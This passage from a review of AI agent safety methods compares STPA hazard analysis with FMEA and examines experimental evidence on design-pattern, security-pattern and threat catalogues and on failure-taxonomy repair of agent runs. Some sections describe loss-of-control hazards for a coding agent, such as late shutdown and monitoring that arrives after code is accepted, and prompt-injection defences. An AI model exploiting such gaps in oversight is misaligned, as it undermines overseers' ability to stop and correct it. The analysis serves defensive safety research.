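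In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied the full procedure to a larger system, a coding agent inside a company that develops frontier AI. They modelled the safety and security staff, the software engineers and the agent as three controllers. One unsafe control action was safety staff shutting an agent down too late, after it had produced something harmful. They describe two ways this could happen without any part failing. Staff may see the danger but have to follow a slow decision procedure, or the warning may sit in a queue before it reaches them. A list of failure modes might include a broken shutdown command, but in both of these cases the command works.

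One analysis combined STPA with FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), which looks for trouble that arises from normal variation in everyday work. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring their agents after a session ends, so a risk score may arrive after a reviewer has accepted the agent's code. Reviewers also read the agent's explanation with its code, so even careful reviewers may check only whether the two match.

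These findings are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about a generic company and acknowledge that they have not confirmed that any of the hazards occur in practice. Language models proposed many of the candidate scenarios. The researchers discarded two of their initial FRAM findings, one because the company's assumed safeguards made it unrealistic. Mylius (2025) studied a research agent in the earlier paper *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* and concluded that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss.

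*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool in which a language model carries out hazard analysis. The controllers include the model, the layer that validates its output and the gate that releases reports. The hazards included an unlogged model call and a report emailed with unresolved errors. The tool's own builders did this analysis, and a careful reviewer might have found the unlogged call without any special method.

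### FMEA and STPA compared

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. They give few details, and refer readers to presentations at MIT workshops for some of the comparisons. Other researchers have found a smaller advantage.

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA, and a second, who had not seen those results, used FMEA. STPA identified 22 hazards and FMEA 21, for a combined total of 30 distinct hazards.

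| Hazards found by | As reported | Counting matched hazards once |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 13 | 11 |
| STPA only | 9 | 11 |
| FMEA only | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 30 | 30 |

The two columns differ because Sulaman and colleagues matched each of two STPA hazards with two FMEA hazards. Their figure of 13 counts the matched FMEA entries, which correspond to 11 STPA entries. On either count, FMEA found eight hazards that STPA missed, which contradicts the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods do.

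The two methods also found similar kinds of hazard. Two of the hazards found only by STPA involved interactions between components, while none of those found only by FMEA did. Leveson's argument implies such a difference, but this one is small. STPA was better at finding the causes of hazards, which Sulaman and colleagues attributed to its prompts about missing, wrong or late commands. They concluded that the methods complemented each other.

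Because each method was applied by only one analyst, some of the difference in results may come from the analysts rather than the methods. The study may also underrate STPA, because several of the hazards it lists under STPA are failures of a part, such as the object detection system. In their handbook, published soon afterwards, Leveson and Thomas treat such failures as causes of hazards and warn against starting from them.

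Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, tested 21 students in three groups. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the events that could combine to cause it. The groups used each method on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or aircraft collision avoidance.

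| Method | Average share of the safety requirements found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure recall, which usually means the share of correct answers that someone finds. But the three figures add up to 100%, so each seems to be one method's share of everything the students wrote down, right or wrong. STPA took the longest, at least for beginners, which seems to conflict with the claim that it costs much less. Still, students using it found slightly more requirements per minute than those using FMEA. The sessions lasted two hours, so STPA groups may have run out of time.

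More findings are useful only if they are sound. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) compared STPA with two other systems-based methods. STPA identified the most risks, but all three had only weak to moderate reliability (whether an analyst gets the same results a second time) and validity, with no significant differences between them. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and Hulme) compared four such methods against a benchmark analysis. STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest rate of false alarms, though again a single analyst applied each method.

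### Replies from the defenders of lists

STPA also relies on a fixed list. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", which is right in a sense, because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses six types, but they cover mostly the same cases. The guarantee applies only to commands that the analyst has put in the control structure, and it doesn't help the analyst think of the circumstances that make them unsafe. For example, a team could check the command "save to memory" against all four types and never think of a planted instruction that takes effect two weeks later, a failure they would have found in Microsoft's taxonomy.

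The procedure also takes a lot of expert time. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If that estimate is right, the work was worthwhile for Google, but a small firm that connects an assistant to its mailbox in an afternoon is unlikely to spend five months on safety analysis. Language models can do some of the work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* reports that they were effective at going through the checklist systematically, with people reviewing the results. Carlucci and colleagues warn that using the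 models can skew which scenarios an analyst considers.

An STPA can become a formality, just as a checklist can. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that any analysis is valid only within its own frame. The more detailed the frame, the greater the risk that people will treat passing the analysis as proof that the system is safe.

The results are also hard to pool. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts working from the same sources would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which are meant to open an analyst's judgements to inspection. But it means that a hundred companies that each ran an STPA could not simply combine their results to find the most common problem, as they could try to do with MAST labels. STPA also has no step for estimating how likely each scenario is. Analysts can rank scenarios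 by the losses they lead to, but Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank theirs without operational data.

Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to group their many scenarios into a manageable set of general types, including "procedural delay" and "feedback missing or delayed". Other companies could look for these types in their own systems, so the types form a small failure taxonomy whose entries describe control loops instead of parts.

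## Whether catalogues help the people who use them

An incomplete catalogue can still help developers think of failures they would have missed, while a thorough one helps nobody if developers misapply it or never open it. Researchers test whether a catalogue helps by giving the same task to people with and without it and comparing the results. They have run such experiments since 1997, mostly on the design patterns of Gamma and colleagues.

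A catalogue might help in three ways. It might lead to better designs, as when the developer of the email assistant copies Dual LLM instead of inventing something weaker. It might prevent omissions, for example by reminding a team that an attacker could poison the assistant's memory. Or it might make communication easier, because a new colleague who sees "Dual LLM" in a comment knows why the planning model never reads the mail. One benefit doesn't guarantee the others, since a team can discuss patterns fluently and still build an insecure assistant.

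Anyone who expects a catalogue to improve designs assumes that its designs are better than what people would otherwise build, and that its users will choose and apply them correctly. Most experiments have tested only the first assumption.

### Patterns against simpler code

Patterns often do more than a particular program needs. In *A Controlled Experiment in Maintenance*, Prechelt, Unger and colleagues (2001) asked whether a pattern is still worth using in that case. Agent developers face the same question. For example, someone who builds Dual LLM into an assistant that only reads mail from colleagues does extra work for protection that the assistant may never need.

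The participants were 29 professional software engineers in Munich with an average of about four years' experience. They worked on four small C++ programs of roughly 280 to 680 lines each. Each program had two versions that did the same thing, one with patterns and one with a simpler design. Each engineer changed two programs before a short course on patterns and two after it. Each time, one of the two programs had patterns and the other did not. The engineers wrote their changes by hand on paper. They knew the experiment was about patterns, but not that each program had two versions.

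One program sent stock prices to displays. Its pattern version used Observer, in which displays register with a data source and the source notifies them of changes. Engineers who had not yet taken the course needed 46.6 minutes to add a second display to this version and 18.5 minutes to add one to the simpler version. After the course the gap was much smaller, but engineers were still slower with the pattern version (20.0 minutes against 16.2). They were faster with it only when the task was to let users add displays while the program was running, which the pattern version could already do, and Prechelt and colleagues call that task "clearly unfair".

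Another program handled communication channels and used Decorator, which adds each extra function, such as compression or encryption, as a layer around the basic channel. Adding error correction took 28.8 minutes with the pattern and 46.2 without it. Of the 15 engineers with the simpler version, 13 made errors, while nobody with the pattern did. But when engineers had to create a channel that both compressed and encrypted data, six of the 14 with the pattern got it wrong, because they had to nest the layers in the right order, while nobody with the simpler version made a mistake. The pattern made the program easier to extend but harder to use correctly, which would be worrying in a safety pattern, where one wrong connection could give the quarantined model access to the send tool.

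Prechelt and colleagues report positive effects in most of their nine tasks, but they count an effect as positive if the pattern added flexibility without taking more time. They discarded one task because its instructions were unclear. In the other eight, the pattern version was clearly better only twice, and one of those two tasks was unfair. They advise engineers to use the pattern when in doubt, because unexpected requirements often come up later. That advice may well be sensible, but they deliberately left such requirements out of the experiment.

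### Repeating the experiment

Vokáč, Tichy and colleagues (2004) repeated the study in *A Controlled Experiment Comparing the Maintainability of Programs*, with 44 paid participants (39 professionals from 11 companies and five students). They used the same programs, course and teacher. The main change was that participants worked on computers and had to make their code run.

The table compares the results for the main programming task in each program. Visitor, in the second row, puts an operation that applies to many classes into one separate object. Abstract Factory, in the last row, uses one object to create a family of related objects.

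| Program and pattern | 2001: 29 people, on paper | 2004: 44 people, on computers |
|---|---|---|
| Stock prices (Observer) | Pattern slower, especially before the course | No significant harm before the course; faster and more often correct after it |
| Logical formulas (Visitor) | No clear difference before the course; pattern slower after it (42.4 against 29.5 minutes) | Pattern version had fewer correct solutions |
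| Communication (Decorator) | Pattern much faster and free of errors | Similar time before the course, 49% less after it; more often correct both times |
| Graphics (Abstract Factory) | Pattern slightly slower (37.5 against 32.0 minutes), not a reliable difference | No overall difference |

The two experiments had opposite results for Observer. Vokáč and colleagues could not trace the reversal to a single cause, although their participants came from more varied backgrounds and knew less about patterns at the start. The results for Visitor are easier to explain. Most participants given the Visitor version did not use the pattern, even though the program contained two examples they could have imitated. They made their changes another way, and more of their solutions were wrong. A pattern can therefore fail because the next developer does not recognise it and works around it.

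Three more teams repeated the experiment in 2011. FORRT's *A controlled experiment in maintenance*, an entry in a database of replications, classifies two outcomes as mixed and one as failed. The results from Brigham Young University both confirmed and contradicted the original, and those from UPM in Madrid were inconsistent with it. Only one result from the Freie Universität Berlin was statistically significant, and it favoured the simpler version of the graphics program.

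In *A Multi-Site Joint Replication of a Design Patterns Experiment*, Krein, Prechelt and colleagues (2016) coordinated small replications at four universities in three countries, limited to the Decorator and Abstract Factory patterns. The effects again differed from site to site, so they looked for participant characteristics that could explain the differences. Experience and knowledge of patterns explained enough of the variation for them to draw conclusions about both patterns, based on 126 people from five universities and 12 companies. They concluded that Decorator is better than the simpler design as long as the developer has some prior knowledge of it. Abstract Factory is mostly equivalent to the simpler design, and developers need more knowledge or experience to benefit from it.

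Krein and colleagues looked for these conditions after seeing that the results conflicted, so their explanations may fit only by chance. Their conclusion about Decorator matches the 2004 experiment, in which the pattern saved time only after the course. It fits the 2001 experiment less well, since Decorator helped those engineers as much before the course as after it. Still, the general lesson is plausible and matters for agents. A design such as CaMeL depends on a separation that looks needlessly complicated to anyone who does not know its purpose, so a developer who inherits the design may remove the separation.

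Reviewers of this research disagree about how to summarize it. In *What Do We Know about the Effectiveness of Software Design Patterns?*, Zhang and Budgen (2012) searched the literature up to the end of 2009 for studies of the 23 patterns in the book by Gamma and colleagues. Ten of the 611 candidate papers described formal experiments, 11 in total. Zhang and Budgen found no firm support for any of the general claims made for patterns. They found some support for the claim that patterns help with maintenance, and some indication that patterns do not help novices learn about design.

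A chapter in O'Reilly's *Making Software* is much more positive. It reports "strong empirical evidence" that patterns improve quality and productivity in maintenance, but leaves open whether they help when a program is first designed. The chapter covers a handful of experiments, all of which Walter Tichy helped to run. Zhang and Budgen's verdict is safer because they searched more widely. Both accounts agree that the best evidence concerns changes to existing programs. Agent catalogues, however, mostly offer advice on building new ones.

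### Whether bad designs cost more

Anti-patterns need the opposite test, which is whether the designs they warn against cause trouble. The closest evidence is on code smells, which are visible signs of poor design, such as a class that does far too much. For *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, Sjøberg and colleagues (2013) hired six professional developers to change four Java systems, which different companies had built to do the same job. Each developer worked for three to four weeks, and a plug-in in their programming software recorded how long they spent on each file. They changed 298 files in total.

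None of the 12 code smells that Sjøberg and colleagues studied was associated with significantly more effort once they accounted for each file's size and number of changes. One of them, Refused Bequest, in which a class ignores much of what it inherits, was associated with less effort. Those two factors, file size and number of changes, explained almost all the variation in effort that their model could explain.

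These adjustments may hide some of the harm that code smells do. A class that does too much is large almost by definition, and a design that scatters one idea over many files forces developers to make more changes. If a smell slows developers by making files bigger, an analysis that holds file size constant will miss that effect. Even so, a team that wants to know where its time will go can measure the size of its files and ignore the list of smells.

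The study covers effort, not safety, so it does not undermine a warning such as the lethal trifecta, which rests on recorded attacks. But it shows that experts can agree for years that a design is bad without anyone checking whether it causes the damage they attribute to it. The "One Key for Everything" entry for the email assistant would need a similar check. Researchers could compare losses from assistants with broad and narrow permissions, adjusting for the fact that those with broad permissions usually do more work.

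### Whether a catalogue leads to a more secure design

Maintenance experiments give people a program in which someone has already applied the pattern. Yskout and colleagues (2015), in *Do security patterns really help designers?*, tested the harder step of choosing and applying patterns. They had 32 teams of master's students on a software architecture course design a banking system of realistic size, some with security patterns and some without. The researchers could not detect a difference between the two groups in the security of the designs or in productivity, but the teams preferred to work with patterns.

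Failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none. If each group had 16 teams, a standard statistical test would have an 80% chance of detecting only a large effect, of about one standard deviation or more. It could easily miss a moderate improvement in the security of the designs. But advocates often claim that security patterns help people with little security expertise, and these students had little, so a dramatic benefit should have shown up.

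Choosing a pattern may be part of the difficulty. In an earlier experiment, *Does organizing security patterns focus architectural choices?* (2012), 90 master's students used security patterns to make a software architecture more secure. The experiment tested annotations that earlier researchers had proposed to make pattern entries easier to use. With the annotations, students had to consider fewer alternatives before settling on a pattern, but they took just as long to choose. Every student had the patterns, so the result is about how to organise a catalogue and doesn't show whether having one helps. It gives modest support to features such as the decision diagram in Liu and colleagues' catalogue, which should also reduce the number of patterns an architect has to compare.

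The evidence from ordinary software design is more favourable. *Distributed Cognition in Software Design* reports an experiment in which people worked on a design problem alone or in pairs, with or without design patterns. Those with patterns produced better designs in less time and were more satisfied with the experience. This result may differ from the banking study's because a designer can usually see whether a program has a sensible structure, whereas a security weakness stays hidden until someone attacks it. The developer of the email assistant is closer to the second situation, because an assistant with a badly implemented Dual LLM answers mail just as well as one with a good implementation.

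### Threat catalogues and omissions

Risk lists such as OWASP's are meant mainly to stop people from overlooking risks. In *A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis* (2023), Labunets, Massacci and colleagues tested threat catalogues on a plan to run airport control towers remotely through cameras and other sensors. Participants had up to two days to identify threats to the system and choose security controls against them.

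Labunets and colleagues used two catalogues. One covers air traffic management and describes 32 threats and 51 controls in 155 pages. The other, from the German Federal Office for Information Security, covers general IT and describes 621 threats and 1,444 controls in about 2,500 pages. Independent experts rated the results from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

| Participants | Catalogue | Rating for threats | Rating for controls |
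|---|---|---|---|
| 4 security experts | One of the two | 4.12 | 3.75 |
| 5 security experts | None | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| 6 air traffic experts without security knowledge | One of the two | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 5 pairs of students | Air traffic | 3.33 | 3.27 |
| 4 pairs of students | General | 3.08 | 3.58 |

The gap between the two groups of security experts is the best result for any catalogue in these experiments, and it is about as strong statistically as a comparison of nine people can be. Labunets and colleagues compared the groups with a rank test, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce an equally lopsided ranking. Four of the nine experts had the catalogue, and there are 126 ways to pick four people from nine, so even a perfect separation between the groups would have a probability of 2 in 126, or about 0.016. The reported probabilities are 0.02 for threats and 0.03 for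 controls.

In a group of only four, one member receiving a 2 instead of a 4 would have lowered the average by half a point. Labunets and colleagues also ran 18 such tests in the study, and about one should fall below 0.05 by chance. Four did, including the two for security experts. The experts who rated the work agreed only moderately, at about 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The result is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but it does not establish how much a catalogue helps.

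The results for air traffic experts matter most to companies that cannot hire security experts. Labunets and colleagues tested whether air traffic experts with a catalogue could match security experts without one. The air traffic experts scored slightly lower, with an average of 2.50, between "poor" and "fair", and the statistical tests established neither a difference nor equivalence between the groups. Labunets and colleagues still recommend a specialised catalogue as the second-best option when security expertise is too expensive. Their data do not support that advice, because no air traffic experts worked without a catalogue, so there is no way to tell whether the catalogues raised their scores, lowered them or had no effect.

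The students had no knowledge of air traffic, and those with the specialised catalogue did not do significantly better than those with the general one. The students' ratings were higher than those of the air traffic experts, but the two can't be compared because the raters expected more from professionals. The study is too small to prove that a small firm would do equally well with a short list for agents or a long general one, although the student results came fairly close to meeting the test for equivalence.

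People's opinions of the catalogues were a poor guide to how well the catalogues worked. The students found the specialised catalogue more useful than the general one, but did no better with it. The security experts who had a catalogue rated their method no more useful than those without one did (3.64 against 3.77 for threats), even though they did much better work. In the banking study, too, teams liked patterns that brought no measurable benefit. These results suggest that a company cannot find out whether a catalogue works by asking its developers whether they like it.

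The security experts' result is not direct evidence of fewer omissions, because the ratings mostly reflected whether threats were specific to the control tower and whether the controls would work. Labunets and colleagues chose not to count threats, because participants could have copied any number of irrelevant ones from the catalogues. In interviews, experienced analysts said they preferred to think of threats themselves and consult a catalogue afterwards to check for gaps. Novices are more likely to look in the catalogue for the answer. One participant saw neighbours get lost in the general catalogue and keep coming back with the same two or three items.

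In earlier work cited by Labunets and colleagues, Riaz and colleagues came closer to measuring omissions. People who had templates for security requirements identified more of the goals that a system's description only implied, but still missed many of the goals they should have found. The evidence that catalogues prevent omissions is therefore encouraging but limited, and it suggests that catalogues help people more if they already know the field. For the email assistant, that would mean having a security engineer list the possible attacks first, then go through OWASP's or Microsoft's entries to look for any the list missed.

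### Names as a form of communication

The simplest experiments changed only the comments in a program. In *Two Controlled Experiments Assessing the Usefulness of Design Pattern Information*, Prechelt, Unger and colleagues (1997) gave students two programs that contained patterns and already had thorough comments. Each student received one of the two programs with 10 to 22 extra comment lines that named and located the patterns.

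In the first experiment, 74 students in Karlsruhe wrote their solutions on paper in Java. In the second, 22 students in St. Louis worked on computers in C++, though some gave up and are not in the results. One program handled tree structures of text and the other was a phone book.

| Program and place | Average time, patterns named | Average time, not named | Correct solutions, patterns named | Correct solutions, not named |
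|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, Karlsruhe | 58.0 minutes | 52.2 minutes | 15 of 38 | 7 of 36 |
| Trees, St. Louis | 52.1 minutes | 67.5 minutes | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Phone book, Karlsruhe | 51.5 minutes | 57.9 minutes | 17 of 36 | 15 of 38 |
| Phone book, St. Louis | 64.1 minutes | 62.7 minutes | 1 of 6 | 1 of 7 |

In Karlsruhe, students who knew which patterns the tree program contained produced about twice as many correct solutions. They took longer on average, partly because students working on paper could hand in a quick wrong answer without noticing the mistake. In St. Louis, the tree task took 23% less time when students had the pattern names. The phone book task in Karlsruhe took about 11% less time with the names. In St. Louis the phone book task was too hard for almost everyone, so that comparison is meaningless.

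None of the four comparisons shows a clear gain in both speed and correctness. In 1997 Prechelt and colleagues concluded that maintainers work faster "and with fewer errors" when they have the pattern names. In the published version, *Two controlled experiments assessing the usefulness of design pattern documentation* (2002), they changed this to faster "or with fewer errors", which fits the data better. Even so, this is a useful gain from about a dozen lines of comments that only reworded what the existing comments already explained.

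The students had all taken a course that covered design patterns. A pattern's name saves time by reminding readers of something they already know, so it would probably do little for someone who had never heard of the pattern. A maintainer who doesn't know the pattern can still use the second half of a comment such as "Dual LLM: do not pass message text to the planner".

Shared names also seem to change how people talk. Unger and Tichy (2000), in *Do Design Patterns Improve Communication?*, analysed conversations between pairs of designers working on a maintenance task. When both designers knew the patterns, they needed less explanation at the start and contributed more equally to the design work. This is direct evidence of easier communication, though that does not guarantee a better result.

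The benefit may extend to security. Genfer, Serbout and colleagues gave developers diagrams with security annotations to help them assess systems built from many small services. Novices gained the most, while senior developers could rely on their experience. In the control tower study, by contrast, knowledgeable people gained the most. The results may differ because the annotations described the system the developers were examining, whereas readers of a threat catalogue have to work out which entries apply, which takes expertise. A novice may therefore get more from an expert's notes on one system than from a general catalogue.

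Easier communication has the most consistent support of the three possible benefits, but the experiments tested it only within a single program or between two designers. Using MITRE ATLAS names across companies is much more demanding, because people who have never met must give the same name to the same event.

### Students, small groups and agent developers

Many of these experiments used students, which weakens some results more than others. Students are suitable for testing whether a catalogue helps beginners, as in the banking study, but less so for estimating what experienced engineers would gain, especially since Krein and colleagues found that knowledge and experience affect whether a pattern helps. The 1997 documentation experiments could overstate or understate the benefit to professionals, who, as Prechelt and colleagues point out, might need the names less or might make better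 use of them.

Small groups make it easy to miss a moderate benefit, as may have happened with the 32 banking teams, and the benefits that do appear tend to look larger than they are. The gap of 1.32 points between the two groups of security experts would probably shrink in a bigger study. Most of the tasks also took less than an hour on programs of a few hundred lines, while patterns are mainly meant to save trouble over years of changes to large systems.

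None of the experiments described here recruited people who were building AI agents. The support for agent catalogues comes mostly from other kinds of evidence, such as the case studies of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues or Yu's reconstruction of rate-limiting code. Attack benchmarks can show that CaMeL stops planted instructions when its inventors or other specialists implement it, but not what happens when an ordinary developer reads the entry for Dual LLM and quickly builds a version for an office mailbox.

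The older results give some reason for caution about predicting whether agent patterns will help developers. Prior knowledge of the patterns seemed to matter most in those experiments, and fewer developers know agent patterns well because they are newer. But the patterns against prompt injection are meant to give a much stronger guarantee than Observer or Decorator. If a developer keeps the send tool away from the model that reads strangers' mail, the benefit does not depend on whether a later maintainer finds the code easy to change.

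An experiment with agent developers would also be easier to score than the earlier ones on security. Researchers could ask two groups to build the email assistant, give only one group the pattern catalogue, and run an automated attacker such as AutoDojo against every result. They could then score each assistant by the share of attacks that succeed and the share of ordinary tasks it completes, instead of relying on raters who only moderately agree. A third group could receive plain advice of the same length as the catalogue, to separate the effect of the patterns from the effect of reminding people about security.

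## Whether failure labels lead to better agents

Testing a repair to an agent is easier than testing a pattern on professional programmers, because researchers only have to run the agent again. But a language model can respond differently to the same request, so a failed run may succeed on the next attempt without any repair. Suppose the email assistant sends a supplier the wrong invoice. A developer labels the failure "no or incomplete verification", adds an instruction to check attachments, and the next run goes well. The label helped only if the assistant does better than it would have after a plain retry, a general reminder to be careful, or a switch to a stronger model.

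The developer may want to fix that one run, so that the supplier gets the right invoice today, or to change the assistant so that it stops making the mistake. A method can be good at fixing individual runs without improving the agent.

### The repairs in the MAST study

In traces from ChatDev, the simulated software company, Cemri and colleagues saw the agent playing the chief product officer end discussions with the chief executive too early. They rewrote the role descriptions so that only the senior agent could end a conversation, and told the test engineer to look for edge cases. Separately, they changed the workflow so that ChatDev, instead of going through its phases once, repeated them, up to a fixed limit, until the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied every review.

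They also changed AG2, which was solving maths problems. The new prompt included an instruction to verify each answer in writing, and the new workflow divided the job among a problem solver, a coder and a verifier.

| System and tasks | Original | New prompts | New workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 programs to write | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval (short coding problems) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
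| AG2 with GPT-4, 200 maths problems | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, 200 maths problems | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |

The usually quoted gains, 9.4 and 15.6 points, come from the first row. With 32 tasks, they amount to three and five extra programs. Cemri and colleagues repeated the AG2 tests six times but mention no repeats for ChatDev. Even if the new workflow fixed five programs and broke none, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided about one time in 16. Cemri and colleagues also attribute the larger gain in one place to an added check of the program against the user's high-level goal, and in another to the repeating workflow. The chief technology officer's confirmation may be that check, but a developer copying the fix would want to know whether the check or the repetition made the difference.

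The evidence from AG2 is stronger. With GPT-4o, both changes produced a statistically significant gain (p = 0.03). With GPT-4, the new prompt helped, but the new workflow improved results by less than a point, which could easily be due to chance.

Cemri and colleagues probably didn't need the taxonomy to find these fixes. They noticed the product officer's behaviour by reading traces, which a developer could do without a list of failure modes. The matching label, "disobey role specification", was one of the rarest in MAST's first set, so a team that started with the most common failures would have worked on something else. Clear roles and a final check are also standard advice. Nobody in the study tried to improve the same systems without MAST, so we can't tell what the labels added.

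The labels were also an unreliable measure of whether a fix had worked. Cemri and colleagues counted them before and after each change and concluded that the new workflows were more effective than the new prompts in both systems. But AG2 solved more problems with the new prompt than with the new workflow, whichever model it used.

They suggest that labels found almost exclusively in failed runs matter more, and name "information withholding" as one of these critical bugs. Their percentages for ChatDev are consistent with 10 successful runs and 20 failed ones, which would mean this label appeared in one run. In MetaGPT, "disobey task specification" was twice as common in successful runs as in failed ones (33.3% against 16.7%). A developer would need data from many more runs to decide what to fix first.

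Switching to a better model may greatly reduce failures, although Cemri and colleagues did not compare their fixes with a stronger model. On the same 100 programming tasks, they found that replacing the small open model CodeLlama-7B with the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B cut the number of failure labels from 801 to 293 in ChatDev and from 580 to 213 in MetaGPT. In AG2, however, moving from GPT-4 to GPT-4o barely changed the original system's score. A developer can try a new model in minutes, so it makes sense to do that before paying for labels, which cost Cemri and colleagues an average of about $1.80 per trace.

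### Repairing a run or just trying again

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, tested whether repair methods correct a failure or merely give the agent another chance to succeed by luck. They ran 200 web tasks, such as finding a fact or changing something on a site, once on each of three systems: AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed. All three systems used DeepSeek-V4-Flash at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness.

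When the researchers repeated 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 new attempts failed. A single success after an agent is repaired is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked.

To control for this, Luan and colleagues built SymTrace, which records every response that the agents receive from models and tools. To test a repair at the eighth step, for example, SymTrace restarts the system and feeds it the recorded responses for the first seven steps. It then adds the repair instruction and lets the rest of the run proceed live. The repaired run therefore has the same history as the failed one up to that step, although chance can still affect what follows.

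They reduced MAST to four labels that suggest a repair:

- The agent violated a constraint of the task.
- It repeated itself or stopped making progress.
- It carried on despite an unresolved error or missing information.
- Its plan, its action and the result did not match.

To repair failures, SymTrace checks each step as the agent completes it. Fixed rules propose failure labels based on signs of trouble, such as a repeated tool call or a timeout, and a language model confirms or rejects each label. At the first step that looks suspicious enough, SymTrace stops the run, returns to that step and prompts the agent to reconsider. The prompt includes the labels and the evidence from the trace.

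This method got one attempt per failure, while the methods that reran the whole task got up to three.

| Method | Attempts | AG2 | CrewAI | Magentic-One | All 536 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled repair at a suspicious step | 1 | 16.4% | 25.0% | 18.8% | 20.2% |
| Plain rerun | 3 | 8.2% | 3.8% | 8.8% | 6.9% |
| Rerun after reflecting on the failed answer | 3 | 4.7% | 2.2% | 6.1% | 4.3% |
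| Rerun with a critic's advice | 3 | 4.1% | 2.7% | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| General advice at a random step | 1 | 2.3% | 4.9% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| General advice at the last step | 1 | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

Labelled repair did best on all three systems, by the widest margin on CrewAI and the narrowest on AG2. General feedback was no better than a plain rerun. Labelled repair rescued 94 failures that three plain reruns did not, while the reruns rescued 23 that labelled repair did not. Using both would have rescued 131 of the 536 failures, or about 24%.

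The gap exists partly because the alternatives were weak. The reflection and critic methods used only the failed final answer, not the trace, and the critic was a fixed paragraph telling the agent to verify its assumptions and evidence. The full reruns also ended with an instruction to return just an answer and a short note on what evidence would be needed, which may have reduced browsing. A fairer comparison would include a method that reads the whole trace and gives free-form advice without a taxonomy.

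Luan and colleagues report that labelled repair took 10 to 15 model calls per rescued run, depending on the system, against 23 to 36 for plain reruns. On CrewAI, however, the logged call count for plain reruns is too low. Plain reruns left 177 failures unrepaired after three attempts each, which makes at least 531 attempts, but the log shows only 254 calls. Either the log missed many calls, or many reruns crashed before reaching the model and so could not have repaired anything. The study counts crashes as failed repairs, so if there were many of them, the plain rerun was a weaker baseline than it appears.

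The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of the label, because labelled repair and general advice at a random step differed in location and evidence as well. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the choice of step and the guidance only together. An agent told that it has just made the same search twice may not also need the label "repeated or stalled progress". Researchers could test this by restarting failed runs from the same step with the same evidence and giving some agents the right label, some a wrong one and some none.

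### Repairs based on imperfect diagnoses

*AgentDebug*, by Zhu and colleagues, uses a different taxonomy of errors: memory, reflection, planning, action and system operations. The method looks for the root error in a failed run, then gives the agent corrective feedback for another try. The project's code page, ulab-uiuc's *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, describes a test set of 200 annotated failures, with 100 from simulated household tasks, 50 from general assistant questions and 50 from online shopping.

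AgentDebug beat the strongest competing diagnosis method by 24% at getting the whole diagnosis right and by 17% at finding the faulty step. Its feedback raised task success by 26% in relative terms, which would take an agent from 50% to 63%, or from 10% to 12.6%. This figure can't be compared directly with the percentage-point gains that Cemri and colleagues report.

*AgentDebugX*, by Zhu, Ye and colleagues, reports a later test that is easier to interpret. Its method rescued 13 of 73 failed assistant tasks (about 18%) with one rerun, while methods in which the agent corrects itself rescued 4 to 6 (5% to 8%). These rates are close to those of Luan and colleagues, although the two groups used different tasks and agents. This gives some reassurance that advice based on a trace helps more than another try.

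Yet AgentDebugX made an exactly correct diagnosis only 28.8% of the time. Other automated methods have struggled too. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), who collected the Who&When failures from 127 multi-agent systems, found that the best of their three methods correctly named the responsible agent 53.5% of the time. A roughly correct hint may be enough to rescue a run, because the agent can work out the rest. Exact labels therefore matter less for rescuing runs than for counting failures.

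*DoVer* (2025) treats a diagnosis as a hypothesis to test. The method makes a small change that should help if the diagnosis is right, reruns the task, and measures progress towards intermediate goals as well as final success. This can expose a wrong diagnosis, but a successful rerun does not prove the diagnosis correct, and the result of a single rerun could easily be due to chance.

Developers may still not know what to change after a failure is labeled correctly. According to *Debugging the Debuggers* (2026), a diagnosis explains a failure without specifying how the next attempt should go. The email assistant's developer could respond to the label "fail to ask for clarification" by editing the main prompt, adding a tool for asking the worker questions, or raising the confidence the assistant needs before it sends anything.

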